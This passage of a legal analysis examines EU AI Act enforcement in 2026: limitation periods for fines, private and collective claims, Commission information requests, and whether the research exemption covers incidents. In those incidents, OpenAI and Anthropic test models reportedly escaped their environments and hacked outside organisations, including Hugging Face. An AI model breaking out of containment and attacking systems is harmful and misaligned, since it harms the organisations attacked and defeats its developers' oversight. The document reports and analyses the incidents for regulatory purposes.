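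Finally, suppose the Commission asks in October 2026 when the provider first assessed Model B's risks. The provider says it did this before release, but the true date is March 2026. The Commission can fine the provider for the false answer even if it can't fine it for the late assessment, because the answer is a separate breach committed when Article 101 already applied. The provider might have objected that the Commission had no reason to ask about a breach it couldn't punish. The Commission could reply that it needs the history of the assessments to judge whether the current one is adequate. A provider that doubts whether a question is lawful should object to it rather than answer misleadingly, because a misleading answer creates a new risk of a fine.

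### How long the Commission has

Recital 169 of the AI Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires "appropriate limitation periods" for fines. The European Commission's procedural regulation sets a basic period of five years. It starts on the first working day after the breach or, if the breach continues or the provider repeats it, on the first working day after the breach ends. The period therefore never starts for a provider that never publishes its training summary.

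Any step the Commission takes to investigate the breach interrupts the period, and a new five years begin. The regulation names four such steps:

- a request for documents or other information;
- a request for access to test the model;
- an invitation to a structured dialogue;
- the opening of fining proceedings.

Informal technical compliance dialogues are not on this list. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that a particular dialogue was part of an investigation, but a formal request would be a safer way to interrupt the period. The step must also concern the breach in question. A request about a model's copyright policy would not obviously interrupt the period for penalising a late notification.

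Each interruption restarts the period, but the Commission can no longer impose a fine once ten years have passed since the period first started. A suspension only pauses the period. This happens while a Commission decision is before the EU courts, and the time spent there is added to the ten-year limit.

Suppose Model B's provider finally publishes its training summary on 30 November 2026:

| What happens next | Latest time for a fine |
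|---|---|
| The Commission takes no step | Early December 2031 |
| It requests information about the missing summary in June 2030 | June 2035 |
| It opens proceedings in March 2034 | Early December 2036, because of the ten-year limit |
| It fines the provider in January 2036, and the courts annul the fine two years later | Early December 2038 |

*ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* shows how much court proceedings can extend the time for imposing a fine. The Commission imposed the fine almost twelve years after the conduct ended, because the courts had annulled the part of an earlier decision that concerned Thyssen Stahl's conduct. The General Court, the lower EU court, held that the limitation period had been suspended during that litigation.

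If the Commission can fine breaches that ended in the first year, it has until early August 2031 at the latest to do so, unless it interrupts the limitation period. For Model B's late notification, the deadline would be early February 2031. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and this period can also be interrupted or suspended.

The Act itself sets the same five-year period for fines in the AI Office's cases about AI systems. For model providers, only the procedural regulation sets the period, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

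The Commission has lost fines before because limitation periods had expired. In March 2022 the General Court partly annulled the air cargo decision for six of the thirteen airlines that had appealed, in some cases on this ground, according to Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*. Total fines fell by about €45 million. IndiaLaw's *Air Canada v Commission* lists Japan Airlines, Cathay Pacific and Latam among the airlines that won on limitation. Air Canada had not raised the point before the General Court, so it had to argue on appeal that the judges should have raised it themselves. A model provider should therefore check whether the limitation period has expired before its first court filing.

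### Authorities, competitors and customers

In *Toshiba*, the Czech competition authority could still penalise the cartel's earlier effects under Czech law. Under the AI Act, national authorities cannot do the same for model providers' breaches in the rules' first year, because only the Commission can fine those providers.

Civil claims avoid the problem with Article 101. Compensation is not a penalty, so neither the Charter's limit on penalties nor the late start of the Commission's powers should prevent a court from considering a breach from autumn 2025. But the AI Act gives competitors and users no express right to damages from a model provider, so they need a basis in national law to sue.

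A company that built a product on Model B and never received usable documentation would have the clearest claim. The duty to provide documentation is meant to help such companies, and the company could perhaps also show the cost of extra testing or a delayed launch. If its contract required the provider to comply with EU law, it might also have a claim under the contract.

Competitors would have a harder time. Some countries, including Germany, let companies sue rivals for breaking rules that regulate conduct on the market. A developer that had paid to document its own model could ask a court to order Model B's provider to document Model B. It would first have to persuade the court that the AI Act's documentation duties are rules of this kind. To claim damages, it would also have to prove that it lost sales or other income because of the breach. An ordinary user would struggle to show any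 loss from a missing summary or a late notification.

Article 110 of the AI Act opened another route for consumers by adding the Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. Under that directive, approved organisations, such as consumer associations, can sue on behalf of groups of consumers and ask a court to stop a breach or order remedies such as compensation. Article 110 was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus brought this forward to 27 July.

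The Omnibus gives only the start date and does not address earlier breaches. A continuing breach is easier to deal with. If Model B's summary was still missing in September 2026, a consumer association could seek an order to publish it without relying on conduct from the first year, but it would have to show that the breach harmed consumers' collective interests.

Compensation for a breach that ended before 27 July 2026 is less certain. The association could argue that Article 110 only adds a procedure for enforcing existing duties, and courts usually apply new procedures immediately. The provider could reply that exposure to a collective claim is a new legal consequence and should not apply to conduct that had already ended. The association seems to have the stronger argument if national law already entitled each consumer to compensation, because the action would then only combine existing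 claims.

Even for later breaches, collective actions are poorly suited to enforcing the model duties, because these actions are for consumers. The main users of the documentation and the training summary are companies that build on a model and authors acting professionally, who are not consumers. They have the most reason to complain, but will usually have to sue by themselves.

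## How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission appears to have used only requests for information, the mildest of its powers. It questioned more than 30 companies in August, and by mid-October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, but as of 6 December it had not announced any.

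### Talks before the powers began

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's gained access to the systems of three organisations.

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, its officials told reporters that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026) reports that each company had briefed the Commission before going public and was going to send more information. One official said the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally". The talks were informal because the Commission could not yet compel the companies to answer.

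### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday, 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Some news reports suggest later dates because they use the date the news came out. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests had gone out that week. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman who said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), dates the Commission's announcement to 1 September.

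The reports also differ on which questions the Commission sent to which companies. Borak and The Star describe one group of more than 30 companies that received questions about both safety and training data. Euractiv, which had interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes two separate sets of requests.

One set went to some of the developers of the most advanced models. It covered:

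- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

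Euractiv's version is probably more accurate. It comes from the responsible commissioner and fits Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The number of companies that received the safety questions is not public.

The recipients' names are not public either. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no safety questions in August may therefore have already answered them.

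Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. To force an answer, the Commission has to make a new request by formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends another request if a company doesn't answer and can fine it only after that. But Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

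The Act supports Righini's view, because Article 101 lists failure to answer a request as a ground for a fine and doesn't require a second request. In practice the Commission will probably send a reminder first, because it would struggle to show that a fine for ignoring a single "simple" request was proportionate.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She named no companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the summer's incidents, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that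 the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

These requests may not have been new. Virkkunen listed the same three topics in October as in August, and she had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests were about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the companies that received the August letters.

However, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Nobody had reported questions that specific in August. The two companies had also been talking to the Commission all summer, so they may have been among the companies it left out of the first round. It therefore seems more likely that the Commission sent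 them separate requests in the first half of October.

Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel opened a special meeting that the Commission had called to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The Commission says the panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and how far people can monitor models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert about a particular model.

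### Requests are not proceedings

Several outlets described the October requests as an investigation. Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Constantin used the same verb. In Italy, Punto Informatico's headline was "Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI" ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI").

The word isn't strictly wrong, because the Commission can investigate a company before it opens proceedings, but it wrongly suggests that the Commission had taken a formal step against the companies. Opening proceedings is the first formal step towards a fine, and the Commission can request information without suspecting a breach.

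On 4 December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The two accounts are compatible because the spokesperson described what the Commission had done, while Bloomberg's sources described its plans.

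| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal nature |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | Informal contact, before the powers began |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests, to more than 30 companies | Formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The scientific panel meets to discuss loss of control | Advice to the Commission |
| By 14 October | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Formal requests for information |
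| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that proceedings could open in December or January | Press report; no decision by the Commission |

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies' first defence will probably be that the incidents happened during testing. Under Article 2(8), quoted by the research organisation Apollo Research, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. According to Recital 25, the Act should not undermine research and development. The exemption covers companies developing products as well as scientists, but for a product it ends with release or first use.

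The limits of this exemption were unclear long before the incidents. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* listed them among the reasons companies were struggling to interpret the Act, along with whether the Act applied during development.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, has made the clearest public case against the Commission. According to Bot Mutiny, Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen models escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

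Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, disagrees. He told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. His argument is about the Act's purpose. To win in court, the Commission would also need support in the Act's text, and its officials have suggested several ways to find it.

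The Commission could treat internal use as a form of release. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the two companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its own guidelines give this only limited support, because a security test is not normally essential to a product or service for others and does not normally affect people's rights. Apollo Research similarly suggests that the Act could apply to AI systems once a company deploys them internally, or once people in the EU, including the company's own staff, use their output. That argument would help the Commission more if the companies were already using the tested models for everyday work. Even then, the duties at issue apply to models rather than systems, and only once a model is placed on the market.

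An unnamed Commission official made another argument to Euronews, saying that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't fit the Act's definitions well. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models attacked the platform. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions effects on the EU market, but it describes the risks a provider must manage, not the models the Act covers.

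Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system complies. The models reached real systems by accident, not in such a trial, so this exclusion doesn't seem to help the Commission.

The Commission's most promising argument is about risk assessment. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission also supports this argument, because it often falls due before training starts, which would make no sense if the exemption removed every duty before release.

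The companies could answer that notification is a narrow exception, and that Article 55 covers development only for models that eventually reach the market. On that reading, the Commission could examine how a company had tested a model once it was released, but not if the company had abandoned the model after a failed test. Excluding abandoned models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the safety duties, but it is a natural reading of an exemption that ends when a model is placed on the market.

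Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its position soon. He told MLex that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out and enter the market on their own. He thinks the risk begins when the technology becomes available, not when a company offers it to the public.

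Scannell concludes that the Act is insufficient for the most advanced models. He told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. This is wrong, because Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. His stronger point is that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet. It would do even less about a model that its developer hasn't released.

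### Which facts would decide the dispute

The most important question is whether each model was already on the EU market at the time of the test. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while Foo describes Anthropic's only as "some of its Claude AI models". If Anthropic was already offering one of these to customers in the EU, the exemption no longer covered that model, and the Commission would not need the more ambitious arguments.

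The Commission could try to extend this to some unreleased versions. Because it treats a model and its later updates as the same model, it could argue that an unreleased version of a model already on sale had been placed on the market before the test. The companies could defeat this argument by showing that the tested models came from new pre-training runs. The same distinction between new models and updates decides whether GPT-5 is an older model, so a developer that calls its models updates to gain extra time weakens its claim to the research exemption.

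If a company released a tested model in the EU later in 2026, the Commission could examine that model's development under Article 55 even on the companies' narrower reading. The Commission would have the most difficulty with a model that was never released in the EU.

Whatever the exemption covers, the Commission probably can't fine a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, so the Commission would have to show that a breach continued after that date, for example because a company still had no adequate assessment of the risk that its models might escape. On 7 September, MLex reported that a new incident had emerged the week before, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website. This incident could be easier to punish because the victim was in the EU and, if it happened in August, Article 101 already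 applied.

The Commission reportedly asked in October about the effect on European organisations, but this is probably less decisive than its official suggested. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. This could help the Commission prove that the risk existed at EU level and that a breach was grave, but not that the Act covered the test.

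The companies' conduct may weaken their defence a little. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. If OpenAI reported it as a serious incident, it will find it harder to argue that the Act was irrelevant, although it could say it reported the hack as a precaution. Both companies have replied to the Commission's questions, so neither seems to have used the exemption as a reason to ignore them.

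### How much has changed since the first year

The Commission had promised to continue its informal dialogues after August and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The known details of its requests largely fit that promise. In August, it did not send safety questions to some companies with which it was already in close dialogue, and it sent copyright questions to companies that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. It formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

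The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began. That is quick for a regulator with a few dozen people to supervise the whole industry, and it suggests that officials had used the first year to decide what to ask. The Commission has been slower to act on the incidents. If it opens proceedings in December or January, five or six months will have passed since the companies disclosed the hacks, long enough for a leading developer to replace the models involved. The slower pace is easier to defend here, because the Commission must expect the companies to challenge its reading of the research exemption in court.

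Supervision has also become more formal. Until August, Mätzler's firm found the AI Office's approach "very cooperative". Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office now expects providers to know whether their models are covered and carry systemic risk, to have their documentation ready and to have appointed a representative. In Mätzler's view, it also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet the requirements in the Code's three chapters.

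Before August, Virkkunen announced that requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. The Commission has since sent mandatory requests for information, but there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model, opened a structured dialogue or ordered a company to change anything.

The biggest change has been the wider range of companies the Commission deals with. Its dialogues in the first year mainly concerned the most advanced models, whereas its August requests went to more than 30 companies on three continents. The Commission also started formal enforcement on copyright and training summaries, where dialogue had achieved least. The requests may have contributed to the rise in published summaries between August and December, though some of the new summaries cover older models that did not need one yet.

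OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, yet they may become the first companies to face proceedings. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less. The Commission can reply that providers must report serious incidents anyway, and that reports are of little use if it never acts on them. That reply is convincing only if companies that hide incidents fare worse than those that report them. If the scientific panel is right that many incidents go unreported, the Commission needs to find some of them, through whistleblowers or its own questions. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic will be worse off for having reported theirs.

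The Commission has not yet issued a decision or a fine, so it is unclear how it will interpret Article 2(8) when it has to defend its interpretation in court, or how severely it will treat a first breach. It is also unclear how far American pressure will influence it. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, and the two companies now closest to proceedings are also American. The Commission has not published the companies' answers to its requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests led any company to change how it tests or secures its models.
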